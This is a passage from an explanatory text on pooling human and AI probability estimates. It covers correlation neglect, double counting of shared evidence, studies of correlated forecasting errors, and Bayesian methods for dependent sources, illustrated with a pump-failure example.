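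The fitted weights are only one way to describe how people use an AI estimate. Kovach and colleagues tested a similar log-odds rule on their photographs, and two other rules predicted new answers better. In one, people keep their belief if it already agrees with the recommendation, and otherwise move part of the way to the nearest belief that does. This result may not carry over to the radiologists, who saw probabilities and not just recommendations, but it is a reason to treat b = 0.26 as an average over many cases rather than a constant that software could subtract. The value of b also depends on what the researchers assume about dependence. It is 0.53 in a version where radiologists allow for shared information across all the abnormalities, though that version fits worse.

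### Do the two errors cancel out?

Underweighting the AI makes a radiologist move too little, and neglecting the overlap often makes her move too far. These errors partly cancel in the manual example. An operator who neglects the overlap and gives the AI full weight reports 8 to 1, when the right answer is 4 to 1. If she instead uses the radiologists' average weights, she reports 2^0.88 × 4^0.26, or about 2.6 to 1 (a credence of 0.725), which is too low.

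In this simple arithmetic, where all the evidence points the same way, the right weight for a radiologist to put on the AI is the share of its evidence that is new to her, 1 − λ. If she gives her own evidence full weight, discounting the AI to 0.26 is correct only at an overlap of λ = 0.74. She moves too little if the overlap is lower and too far if it is higher. A radiologist who discounts every prediction equally will sometimes be right by chance, but she isn't correcting for the overlap, because her discount doesn't change with it.

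A uniform discount also can't correct a move in the wrong direction, because it only makes the move smaller. Agarwal and colleagues grouped their cases by the effect that neglecting the overlap should have, and measured how the AI changed the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the panel's verdict. A negative change is an improvement.

| What neglecting the overlap does to the radiologist's move | Observed change in error | Change for a Bayesian |
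|---|---|---|
| Right direction, but no larger than it should be | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, possibly too large | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The AI improved accuracy only in the first row, and by less than half of what was possible. The overall average of about zero therefore combines gains in some cases with losses in others. The losses are also the best evidence that radiologists neglect the overlap between their information and the AI's. Someone who underweighted the AI but allowed correctly for shared information would move too little in every case, but would still be more accurate than without the AI.

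Persuading people to trust a good AI more may therefore backfire. If radiologists raised b from 0.26 to 1 and still ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, their estimates would improve when the AI's evidence was mostly new but get worse when it repeated what they had seen on the X-ray. Wrong adjustments would become about four times as large on the log-odds scale.

### A model of what neglect costs

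Amin and colleagues calculate how much neglecting overlap increases the loss of a person who otherwise makes no mistakes. She wants to estimate a quantity Y, such as the remaining life of a pump, and her loss is the expected squared error. They measure information by precision, which is one divided by the variance. Before anyone looks at the pump, the prior for Y has mean μ_0 and precision τ_0.

The world contains many cues, each equal to Y plus an independent random error with the same variance. The person has some of these cues and averages them into a signal H with precision τ_H. The AI averages its own set into a signal A with precision τ_A. Precision is proportional to the number of cues, so a more capable AI is one with more cues. The overlap coefficient λ is again the share of the AI's cues that the person also has.

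The AI's signal then splits into a known part and a new part:

A = λH + (1 − λ)Ã

The term λH is what the person could have predicted from her own signal. The other signal, Ã, is independent of H once Y is fixed, and it contains everything that the AI can add. A Bayesian would separate the two and combine H with Ã. A person with correlation neglect instead treats A as wholly new and weights each source by its precision, which gives the estimate

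(τ_0·μ_0 + τ_H·H + τ_A·A)/T, where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

To find her loss, consider the errors of the prior, H and A. If they were independent, the expected squared error would be 1/T. But H and A share cues, so their errors have a covariance of λ/τ_H. In the squared error this covariance appears twice, multiplied by the weights τ_H/T and τ_A/T, which adds 2λτ_A/T². The loss is therefore

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

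A person who ignores the AI has a loss of 1/(τ_0 + τ_H). More AI evidence always lowers the term 1/T, but at first it also raises the penalty for overlap. A weak AI helps only if the drop in 1/T is larger than the penalty.

The table gives the loss for three levels of AI precision when τ_0 = τ_H = 1 and λ = 2/3, so that the person already has two thirds of the AI's cues. Without the AI, her loss is 0.500. The fourth column gives the loss if she neglects the overlap but applies the radiologists' discount, giving the AI only 26% of its proper weight.

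| AI precision τ_A | AI alone | Person neglects overlap, full weight on AI | Person neglects overlap, 26% weight on AI | Bayesian with both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.473 | 0.455 |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.449 | 0.459 | 0.400 |

The weak AI in the first row raises the loss of a person who takes it at face value from 0.500 to 0.507. Its new information would lower a Bayesian's loss by 0.017, but this person's misuse of it adds 0.024. At τ_A = 1 the benefit of the new information is larger than the harm from misuse, and her loss falls to 0.481. At τ_A = 1.5 the AI has all of her cues and some of its own, so she would do best to copy it, but she mixes in her own signal and does worse than the AI alone.

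The fourth column also shows whether the two errors cancel. With the two weaker AIs, discounting the AI's estimate reduces the harm from neglecting the overlap, and with the weakest it brings the person close to the Bayesian. With the strongest AI, discounting does slight harm. If there were no overlap and τ_A = 1, discounting would raise the loss from 0.333 to 0.405.

Two values of λ separate the possible outcomes for the person who gives the AI full weight. Below λ = 1/2, most of what the AI offers is new to her, and any AI lowers her loss, however weak it is. Above 1/2, the AI helps only if its precision exceeds (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.667 in this example. The upper bound is

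1/2 + τ_H/(2(τ_0 + τ_H))

or 0.75 with these numbers. Above it, no AI is both strong enough to help her and weak enough to need her: either the person alone or the AI alone always does better than the two together. At λ = 2/3 there is a narrow range, with τ_A between 0.667 and about 1.11, in which the assisted person beats both. For a Bayesian there are no such thresholds, because more information never makes her estimate worse on average.

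### Does the overlap stay the same as AI improves?

These thresholds are useful for planning only if λ stays roughly constant as τ_A grows. Amin and colleagues argue that it does. Suppose the AI can reach 100 cues in a field and the operator already has 60 of them. If the AI picks up cues at random, a weak model with 10 cues will share about 6 with her, and a stronger one with 50 will share about 30, so the overlap is about 0.6 of the AI's cues in both cases. On this view, λ is a property of the field, and an engineer could measure it with today's model and rely on it for the next.

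This argument assumes that the model's cues are picked at random. A model that learns from text probably learns common knowledge first, and an experienced operator already has that knowledge. If the model's first 20 cues were all familiar to her, λ would start at 1. It would fall to 0.75 by the time the model had 80 cues, including all 60 of hers, and reach 0.6 only when the model had all 100. Early models would then do more harm than the formula predicts for λ = 0.6, and improving them would help sooner than it predicts, because improvement would raise τ_A and lower λ together.

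The paper acknowledges that the overlap can also change when the set of reachable cues changes. If the plant connects the AI to vibration sensors that yield another 100 cues, none of which the operator can read, the overlap at full capability drops from 0.6 to 0.3. The paper's example of a stable series runs from GPT-3 to GPT-5, but GPT-3 worked only with text and its successors also accept images. People's habits also affect the overlap. An operator who stops listening to the bearings and spends her time on the sensor charts will share more with the AI, even if the AI hasn't changed. The assumption of a stable λ therefore seems reasonable over short periods with fixed inputs and working habits, but doubtful over several generations of models. Amin and colleagues leave measuring λ in real fields to later work.

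### Counting the same evidence three times

If software pools the AI's estimate with the judgment of a person who has already used it, the software counts the AI's evidence again. In the manual example, the passage counts once in the operator's own opinion, a second time when she adds the AI's estimate to that opinion, and a third time when the software multiplies her odds by the AI's.

| Stage | Times the passage counts | Times the AI's other evidence counts | Odds of failure | Credence |
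|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator before reading | 1 | 0 | 2 to 1 | 0.667 |
| Operator after reading, neglecting the overlap | 2 | 1 | 8 to 1 | 0.889 |
| Multiplicative pool of her report and the AI's | 3 | 2 | 32 to 1 | 0.970 |
| Correct combination | 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.800 |

The pooled figure is 0.970, the same as with full uptake in the original example, but here it is further from the true value. At the earlier threshold of 0.95, the AI would again replace the pump, and the expected loss is now 3 units.

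Most people don't fully take up an AI's evidence. With uptake β, the multiplicative pool counts the shared passage 2 + β times and the AI's other evidence 1 + β times. With the radiologists' average weights, the operator reports odds of 2.6 to 1, below the correct 4 to 1. Multiplying by the AI's odds then gives 10.6 to 1, or 0.913. A plant could therefore find its operators too cautious and still end up with an overconfident pool.

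The model of Amin and colleagues gives a similar result for squared error. At λ = 2/3 and τ_A = 1, the assisted person's expected squared error is 0.481, slightly lower than without the AI. If software then combines her estimate with the AI's as though she had never seen it, the error rises to 0.542, which is worse than her judgment alone. The software would also calculate an expected squared error of 0.25, less than half the true value.

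Correcting for what the operator read removes only one of the extra counts. Suppose it is known that she multiplied her own odds by the AI's full 4 to 1, and the software divides her 8 to 1 by that figure, as the uptake formula allows. This restores her original 2 to 1, the odds she would have reported before seeing the AI's estimate. Multiplying by the AI's 4 to 1 then gives 8 to 1, which still counts the passage twice, because her original odds and the AI's estimate both included it before she looked at the screen.

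## How much human judgment is already inside the AI's estimate?

In the manual example, the AI's estimate already contained the operator's evidence before she looked at the screen. A language model can similarly pick up people's arguments, base rates and mistakes from its training text. Human judgment can also enter more directly, when the model's prompt or search results include people's forecasts on the question it is answering.

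### What shared text does and does not imply

Two estimates can draw on the same book without being redundant, because each reader may take something different from it. Suppose a manual says that this type of pump often fails soon after a seal replacement, and also gives a table of failure rates by running hours. The operator remembers the remark about seals, which favours failure by 2 to 1 for this pump. The AI has learned the table, which favours failure by 4 to 1. If the two facts are conditionally independent, the correct odds are 8 to 1, the same as if the operator and the AI had learned from different books. The odds drop to 4 to 1 only if the AI's estimate already includes the remark about seals. The overlap λ therefore depends on which parts of the text each side uses for this pump, not on how much of it both have read.

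A mistake in the text should be left out entirely, not just counted once, as with the faulty pressure gauge. Suppose the remark about seals is wrong and supplies half of the log-odds behind the AI's 4 to 1. Without it, the operator would be at even odds and the AI at 2 to 1, so the correct credence is 0.667. Software that multiplies the two reported odds gets 8 to 1, or 0.889, and software that counts the remark only once still gets 4 to 1, or 0.800.

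Private observations don't protect against this kind of error. The operator may listen to the bearings while the AI processes the sensor record, and neither may have the other's data. But if both learned from a handbook that overstates the significance of vibration, both will overrate their evidence and err in the same direction.

### Do models from different companies make the same errors?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a single-author preprint, looked for shared errors in forecasts. Spiro gave three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model received each question with some background and had to reply with a single probability. Its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

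The errors of the three models had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.77, with the highest correlation, 0.82, between GPT-4o and Claude. All three also gave probabilities that were too high on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 27% of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right, and the correlation was 0.78. Spiro concludes that the models behave like "a single oracle with noise", and suggests overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes, but the study doesn't separate them.

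The figure of 0.77 exaggerates how much the models repeat each other's mistakes, because both errors in each pair are calculated by subtracting the same outcome. In the earlier example, an operator and an AI judge independently, and each recognises 80% of failing pumps and 80% of sound ones. With even prior odds, each reports an 80% chance of failure after an alarm and 20% otherwise. Neither ever reports 0% or 100%, so both are always too low when the pump fails and too high when it doesn't. By Spiro's measure their errors have a correlation of 0.64, although they share no evidence and make their mistakes independently.

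These two imaginary sources are also about as accurate as Spiro's models. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is 0.16, compared with 0.161 for Claude and about 0.18 for the other two models. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. The error correlation ρ is calculated with the outcome held fixed, so if Spiro's models resembled the imaginary sources, an overall correlation of 0.77 would correspond to a ρ of only about 0.36. A proper correction would need separate correlations for "yes" and "no" outcomes, which the preprint doesn't report.

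Spiro also estimates that the three models amount to about 1.3 independent ones. The usual formula for this effective number, k/(1 + (k − 1)r) for k sources with correlation r, gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.2. But it would give only 1.3 even for three independent sources like those in the pump example, because it measures how much averaging reduces the squared error, and averaging makes poor use of separate evidence. Spiro's estimate is therefore a good reason not to expect much from averaging several models, but weaker evidence that the models have nothing to add to one another.

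Models whose estimates correlate with each other also may not correlate with people. Their training procedure could give three models the same error, one that no engineer would make. In Spiro's data, the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084, far better than any of the models, so it evidently had information they lacked.

### Did human forecasts move towards the models?

Spiro next tested whether people had adopted the models' opinions. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the study compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20 between its shift and the direction of the models. But news that brought the crowd closer to the truth would have the same effect if the models were also close to the truth. To separate the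 two explanations, Spiro fitted the equation

crowd's shift = c₀ + c₁ × (outcome − earlier crowd forecast) + c₂ × (model forecast − earlier crowd forecast)

The coefficient c₂ measures how much the crowd moved towards the models beyond its movement towards the truth. Its estimate was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.073. If the models were 10 percentage points above the crowd, the crowd would have moved about 0.2 points towards them, though the data are compatible with anything from no movement to 0.7 points.

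Spiro reads this as a failure to detect influence, not as proof that there was none. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and the site reports a median, which a few people copying a model can hardly shift. The second crowd forecast could also come as little as two months after the launch, before GPT-4o existed, so the forecasts Spiro collected in 2025 may differ from what ChatGPT told people at the time.

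A third test compared the models' average error on each of five topics with the crowd's. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the correlation was 0.87. For example, the models and the crowd both overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by 25 percentage points. On later questions, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro concludes that the models inherited people's existing biases, which would be direct evidence of human judgment inside the AI's estimate.

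The data are too sparse to support that conclusion. Each correlation uses only five points, the technology figure for the earlier period comes from 16 questions, and a statistical test found no significant change between the periods. Shared outcomes may again explain part of the resemblance. If unusually few of those 16 technology questions resolved as "yes", both the crowd and the models would look too optimistic about technology, regardless of what information each had used.

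### Errors that people and models share

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on benchmarks from forecasting and social science. Telling the model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

The correlation matters most to someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. An operator can cheaply learn how the AI's forecasts relate to her own by asking for many of them, but she has to wait for pumps to fail to learn how they relate to the truth. Byun and Wilder ask when she can be sure that using the AI will improve her forecasts, whatever its true quality within the range she considers plausible. For normally distributed errors and a squared-error loss, the condition is

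γ < δ × (share of the variance in her own forecasts that is error)

Here γ is the highest plausible covariance between her errors and the AI's, and δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. If 40% of the variance in her forecasts is error, δ must be more than 2.5 times γ. If their errors are uncorrelated, any AI known to be at least slightly informative meets the condition. The more the AI's errors resemble hers, the more informative it must be, or the less accurate she must be, for her to use it safely.

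Studies of reasoning also find that people and language models make similar mistakes. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted wrong answers to reasoning tasks into categories and found roughly the same proportions for models as for people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem can raise or lower accuracy in both people and models, and that different models tend to fail on the same items. These results make shared errors more plausible, but they don't identify training text as the cause, because a misleadingly worded problem may mislead people and models separately. Pooling is affected by whether a model and a person go wrong on the same question, and similar proportions of each type of error don't show that they do.

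### When the model sees a human forecast

A model's training text may include human forecasts on the exact question someone later asks it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a question about whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning on the prediction market Manifold since May 2023. A model that learned from those pages, or found them in a search, could match the market's accuracy by repeating its probability. Pooling that model's estimate with the market's would count the traders' evidence twice.

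*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested how models use a human forecast when they are given one directly. GPT-4 and Claude 2 first forecast 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The outcomes were still unknown, so neither model could have learned them in training. The researchers then gave each model the human crowd's median forecast, reminded it that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong, and asked it to revise its own forecast if appropriate.

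| Brier score (lower is better) | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's first forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Model's forecast after seeing the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Plain average of machine and human forecasts | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The human median improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but a plain average did better still. To see why, let M be the model's Brier score, H the crowd's, and C the average product of their errors on the same question. If the model moves a share w of the way towards the crowd, its new score is

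(1 − w)²·M + w²·H + 2w(1 − w)·C

GPT-4's M is 0.17. If H = 0.15 and C = 0.10, the plain average (w = 0.5) scores 0.13, as observed. A model that moves only a quarter of the way toward the human forecast then scores 0.14, as GPT-4 did. A model that moves halfway on average also scores 0.14 if its moves vary randomly between questions with a standard deviation of 0.25. Imperfect absorption can therefore mean moving too little or moving by amounts unrelated to which forecast is better, and plain averaging avoids both problems.

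The models moved further when the crowd's median was further from their own forecast, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87 between the gap and the size of the move. But a model that always moved the same fraction of the way would have a correlation of 1, so these correlations don't show that the models gave the crowd more weight when it deserved more trust.

Double counting can also occur when a model has revised its forecast after seeing a human's, because the revised forecast already includes some of the human's judgment. Suppose the plant's AI reads the operator's private 2 to 1 and adds half of it, in log-odds, to its own 4 to 1. It then reports about 5.7 to 1. If the software multiplies this by the operator's 2 to 1, it gets 11.3 to 1, or a probability of 0.919, instead of the correct 8 to 1, or 0.889. If the AI had added all of it, the result would be 16 to 1, or 0.941. The plain average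 in the experiment avoided this problem because the researchers had kept the model's first forecast.

### Models that track the market price

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly asks models for probabilities of future events. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms. For one of its leaderboards, the prompt includes the platform's current forecast, which is usually about ten days old when answers are due. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several models copied this figure. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market values in its prompts. It gave the exact market value on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation was half a percentage point. GPT-4.5 still ranked first among models on market questions, ahead of several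 newer ones.

A model that copies the market price adds almost nothing to it, like an operator who copies the AI's screen. A developer who sets weights by past accuracy can miss this, because a copy of an accurate forecast is just as accurate and would get a high weight. Bastani and colleagues therefore also rank models that receive no market forecasts.

A model that is given the market price can still forecast less accurately than the price alone. The four highest-ranked model entries on an early leaderboard in ForecastBench (2025) all had the crowd's forecasts in their prompts. The top entry had a Brier score of 0.107 on market questions (lower is better). Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, calculate that the market price alone would have scored about 0.097 on the same questions.

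*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of ForecastBench's public data as of August 2026, found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts with enough resolved market questions had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and nine had one above 0.99. ForecastBench had also run its own models on the same questions with and without the price. They typically scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on an index where higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better.

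Dominus warns that a forecast close to the market price may not have been copied from it, since a good forecaster who reads the same news can reach the same figure. Many entrants also don't publish their prompts. The human experts in the comparison had seen the prices too, so their forecasts are no purer a sample of private judgment than the models'. One expert wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

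### Can a model add to the market price?

In the AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, several AI agents search the news and make separate forecasts. Another agent investigates their disagreements, and a final step pushes the combined probability away from 50%. The researchers tested whether the resulting forecast adds anything to market prices by looking for the weighted average of forecast and price that had the lowest Brier score.

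| Questions | System alone | Market price alone | Weighted average | Weight on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from ForecastBench's markets | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 |
| 1,610 from heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |

On the heavily traded markets, the system was less accurate than the price, but combining the two gave an error about 4% lower than the price's alone, which a copy of the price could not have done. The 1,610 questions cover only 322 markets, each asked about on five dates, so the gain is less certain than the number of questions suggests. The 95% interval for the system's weight in the combination runs from 0.12 to 0.47.

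These scores also show roughly how similar the system's errors were to the market's. Solving the formula from the silicon crowd example for C gives about 0.096, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.8, ignoring any average bias. That is as high as the correlation among Spiro's models, and the shared outcomes inflate it in the same way. The system still received a third of the weight, so a system can add useful new evidence even when this correlation is high.

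In the first row of the table, the market price seems to add nothing to the system's forecasts, probably because the system had already used it. Alur and colleagues conclude from this row that the price adds nothing, but the score of 0.075 matches the version of the system that had the price in its prompt. Without the price, the system scored 0.085 on these questions. Similarly, the AI's estimate adds nothing to the report of an operator who has fully absorbed it.

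To get forecasts made without the price, the researchers left it out of the prompt and blocked the largest prediction-market sites from the system's searches. They also used an AI judge to flag search results that might reveal later events. After auditing 502 of the judge's decisions by hand, they estimated that about 1.65% of results revealed such events. Removing every flagged result changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. However, this second check was for leaked outcomes and would not catch a news story that quotes the betting odds.

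Systems without such a block may look up market prices on their own. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast American interest-rate decisions about as well as the market. Explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in this criticism, but a system that relies heavily on market prices would be a poor independent check on the market.

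Even if market sites were blocked perfectly, the system's forecasts would not be independent of market prices. With the sites blocked, Alur and colleagues measured the average squared gap between the system's forecast and the market price on 1,750 questions about open markets. The gap was 0.091 when the system could not search and 0.052 when it could. They take the smaller gap as a sign of better forecasts, which is reasonable because prices tend to be accurate. But the gap would also shrink if the searches found news that traders had already read, and a pool that multiplied the system's odds by the market's would count that news twice.

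## How does a Bayesian combine sources known to be dependent?

A pooling rule uses only credences. A Bayesian decision maker also uses a model of how people and machines arrive at their credences, and can therefore allow for the evidence that those people and machines share. Koliander and colleagues call this the supra-Bayesian approach. The decision maker starts with a prior, treats each reported credence as an observation, and updates by Bayes' rule. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* compares the human mind, as an instrument for assessing uncertainty, to a ruler or a balance. Someone who reads two kilograms off an old balance considers how often it shows that figure for lighter or heavier objects. Similarly, the plant's manager, as decision maker, considers how often this operator says 80% about pumps that are going to fail and how often she says it about sound ones.

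P. A. Morris developed this approach in the 1970s. *Combining Expert Judgments*, which justifies multiplication for a single expert, also covers panels. It proves that a decision maker can treat a panel's reports as the statement of one calibrated expert, once he has worked out a composite figure for their joint information. To find that figure he needs the joint probability of all the reports:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(all reports | claim true) / P(all reports | claim false)

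To combine dependent sources, a Bayesian needs to know how often they err together as well as how reliable each is alone. Suppose again that the operator and the AI each raise the alarm for 80% of failing pumps and 20% of sound ones. A double alarm has a likelihood ratio of 16 if they judge independently and 4 if one copies the other, but the ratio can also fall outside this range. Suppose every false alarm is caused by a passing lorry that misleads both of them, while each catches every fault that the other misses. Both alarms then go off for 60% of failing pumps and 20% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is only 3, so a double alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm from one source considered alone, which has a ratio of 4. Disagreement proves that the pump is failing, because exactly one alarm goes off for 40% of failing pumps and for no sound ones. At the other extreme, if false alarms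 never coincide, a double alarm proves that the pump is failing.

In Jouini and Clemen's (1996) method, the decision maker first describes each source's bias and precision, then links the sources with a copula, a function that specifies how they depend on each other. The decision maker can then change the assumed dependence without revising the descriptions of individual sources.

### Two estimates with correlated errors

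Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a model of this kind that is easy to work with when errors follow a normal distribution. Suppose the operator and the AI each estimate how many weeks the pump has left. Neither is biased, their errors have standard deviations σ_H and σ_A, and the errors have correlation ρ. If the manager has no information of his own, his best estimate is an average with weight w_H on the operator and 1 − w_H on the AI. The variance of its error is

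w_H²·σ_H² + (1 − w_H)²·σ_A² + 2w_H(1 − w_H)·ρσ_Hσ_A

Setting the derivative with respect to w_H to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

w_H = (σ_A² − ρσ_Hσ_A) / (σ_H² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Hσ_A)

*Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) credits this formula to Bates and Granger's 1969 paper on forecasting. The table applies the formula to an operator whose typical error is twice the AI's (σ_H = 2, σ_A = 1). The AI estimates 10 weeks and the operator estimates 11.5.

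| Error correlation ρ | Weight on operator | Weight on AI | Combined variance | Combined estimate (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 10.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 9.5 |
| 0.95 | −0.75 | 1.75 | 0.33 | 8.9 |

At ρ = 0.8 the operator's weight is negative, and the combined estimate is lower than both reports, because her errors tend to go in the same direction as the AI's and to be larger. When the AI is one week too high, she is on average 1.6 weeks too high. If her estimate is above the AI's, both are probably too high, hers by more. With these numbers, the AI's expected error is a third of the gap between them, so a gap of 1.5 weeks suggests that the AI is half a week too high.

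Strong dependence can be as useful as independence. The combined variance is 0.80 at ρ = 0, rises to 1.00 at ρ = 0.5, and falls back to 0.80 at ρ = 0.8. If ρ were 1, the operator's error would always be exactly twice the AI's. The gap between their estimates would equal the AI's error, and the manager could subtract it from the AI's estimate to get the exact answer.

The operator's weight is zero when ρ = σ_A/σ_H, here 0.5. Her forecast has this correlation if she copies the AI's number and adds unrelated noise. Radchenko and colleagues point out that such a forecast contains no new information, so the best course is to ignore it. Her weight becomes negative only at a higher correlation. If the two sources are equally accurate, each gets half the weight at any ρ below 1, and dependence only reduces how much information the second source adds. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the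 Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express such losses as the smaller number of independent sources that would be equally informative.

These gains depend on knowing ρ, and Winkler found the combined distribution "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence". If the manager assumes independence when ρ is really 0.8, he expects a variance of 0.80 but gets 1.31, which is worse than the AI alone. The opposite mistake, assuming ρ = 0.8 when the errors are independent, is worse still and gives a variance of 2.22.

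The weights are least stable when two sources are highly correlated and almost equally accurate. At ρ = 0.95 and σ_A = 1, the operator's weight jumps from −0.38 to 1.45 if σ_H falls from 1.1 to 0.9. *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* identifies this instability as an important reason why weights that allow for dependence tend to perform poorly in practice. Forecasters therefore usually set negative weights to zero. Radchenko and colleagues find that this often helps, but that zero is an arbitrary limit. In the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, a limit chosen for performance could reduce errors by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment, compared with equal weights.

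### Sources that share observations

Correlation describes how errors move together but not why. In the 1971 version of his paper, Zeckhauser starts from a cause, which is shared observations. Two investigators estimate the same average from samples of n₁ and n₂ observations, with m observations appearing in both. They know m but don't know which observations they share. He compares them to the examiners of a doctoral candidate, who have seen some of the same answers but could hardly list which ones.

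The best combined estimate gives each investigator a weight proportional to the number of observations that only he has:

weight on the first = (n₁ − m) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2m)

In Zeckhauser's example, one investigator has 30 observations with a mean of 3.93, the other has 40 with a mean of 4.25, and they share 10. The weights are 20/50 and 30/50, which gives a combined mean of 4.122. This result is as precise as a single sample of 54.5 observations. Someone who could identify the shared observations would have 60, so not knowing which ones overlap loses the equivalent of 5.5 observations. Someone who ignored the overlap would count 70 and get a mean of 4.113, which is almost the same, so the error would mainly be overstated confidence.

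When both investigators average their data correctly, the weights in this model are never negative, because neither can share more observations than he has. If all of the first investigator's observations are also in the second's sample, his weight is zero. A negative weight requires something besides overlap, such as an operator who exaggerates whatever she has in common with the AI.

Clemen (1987), in a paper with the same title as Zeckhauser's, studied experts with shared information in normal and yes-or-no (Bernoulli) examples, and reported "surprising general insights" about how dependence affects the posterior. The effects can be odd even in a small yes-or-no case. Two inspectors report to a manager on how often a type of pump fails. Each has examined two pumps, and they had one pump in common, though they don't know which. If one reports two failures and the other reports one, the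 shared pump must have failed, so the manager knows that two of the three pumps failed.

Now suppose that each inspector reports one failure. Either the shared pump failed and the other two were sound, or the shared pump was sound and the other two failed. For a failure rate θ, the probability of these reports is

θ(1 − θ)² + θ²(1 − θ) = θ(1 − θ)

This depends on θ in the same way as the probability of one inspector's report alone. The second inspector's report therefore adds nothing when it agrees with the first, even though he examined a pump that the first inspector had never seen. The manager would learn something from the second report if the inspectors disagreed.

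### Dividing out the common evidence

If the decision maker can identify the shared evidence, he can remove the extra copy directly. He multiplies the two posterior odds and divides by the odds that the common evidence would justify on its own:

combined odds = (operator's odds × AI's odds) / odds on the common evidence

Engineers use this rule in networks of sensors that share estimates. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) presents it as the exact Bayesian solution and warns that leaving out the division eventually makes the whole network overconfident, a fault called rumour propagation or data incest.

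The rule works because each party's posterior odds are the product of the prior odds, the likelihood ratio of the common evidence and the likelihood ratio of the private evidence. Multiplying the two parties' posterior odds therefore counts the prior and the common evidence twice, and the division removes one copy of each. The earlier correction for a shared base rate is the special case in which the parties share only the prior.

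In the running example, the operator who has fully absorbed the AI's estimate reports 8 to 1 and the AI reports 4 to 1. Both reports include the sensor record, which justifies 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 8 × 4 / 4 = 8 to 1. If the operator had absorbed only half of the AI's evidence, she would report 4 to 1, the common part would justify 2 to 1, and the combined odds would still be 4 × 4 / 2 = 8 to 1. In the manual example, before she reads the AI's estimate, the common passage justifies 2 to 1, so the combined odds are 2 × 4 / 2 = 4 to 1.

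The rule assumes that each report is a correct posterior for the evidence behind it. In the manual example, an operator who reads the AI's estimate and overlooks the overlap reports 8 to 1, although her evidence supports only 4 to 1. All of the AI's evidence is now common to both, so the rule gives 8 × 4 / 4 = 8 to 1 and does not correct her mistake.

The evidence that remains after the division must also be conditionally independent, an assumption that *Factor Graphs for Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) states for its measurements. Two parties' evidence can violate this assumption even if they share none of it. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* gives an abstract example that can be applied to the pump. Suppose the operator knows only whether the vibration is high and the AI knows only whether the temperature is high. Each reading is high half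 the time, and neither helps predict the other. The chance of failure is 80% if only one reading is high and zero if neither is. If both are high, the pump is usually running at full load, and the chance is 40%.

When both readings are high, the operator and the AI each give 60%, the average of the 80% and 40% failure rates. The prior is even and they have no evidence in common, so there is nothing to divide out, and multiplying their odds gives 69%. The correct figure is 40%. With different failure rates for the four combinations, the correct figure could be 90% for the same two reports. The manager therefore has to know how the sources' evidence interacts, as well as that they share none.

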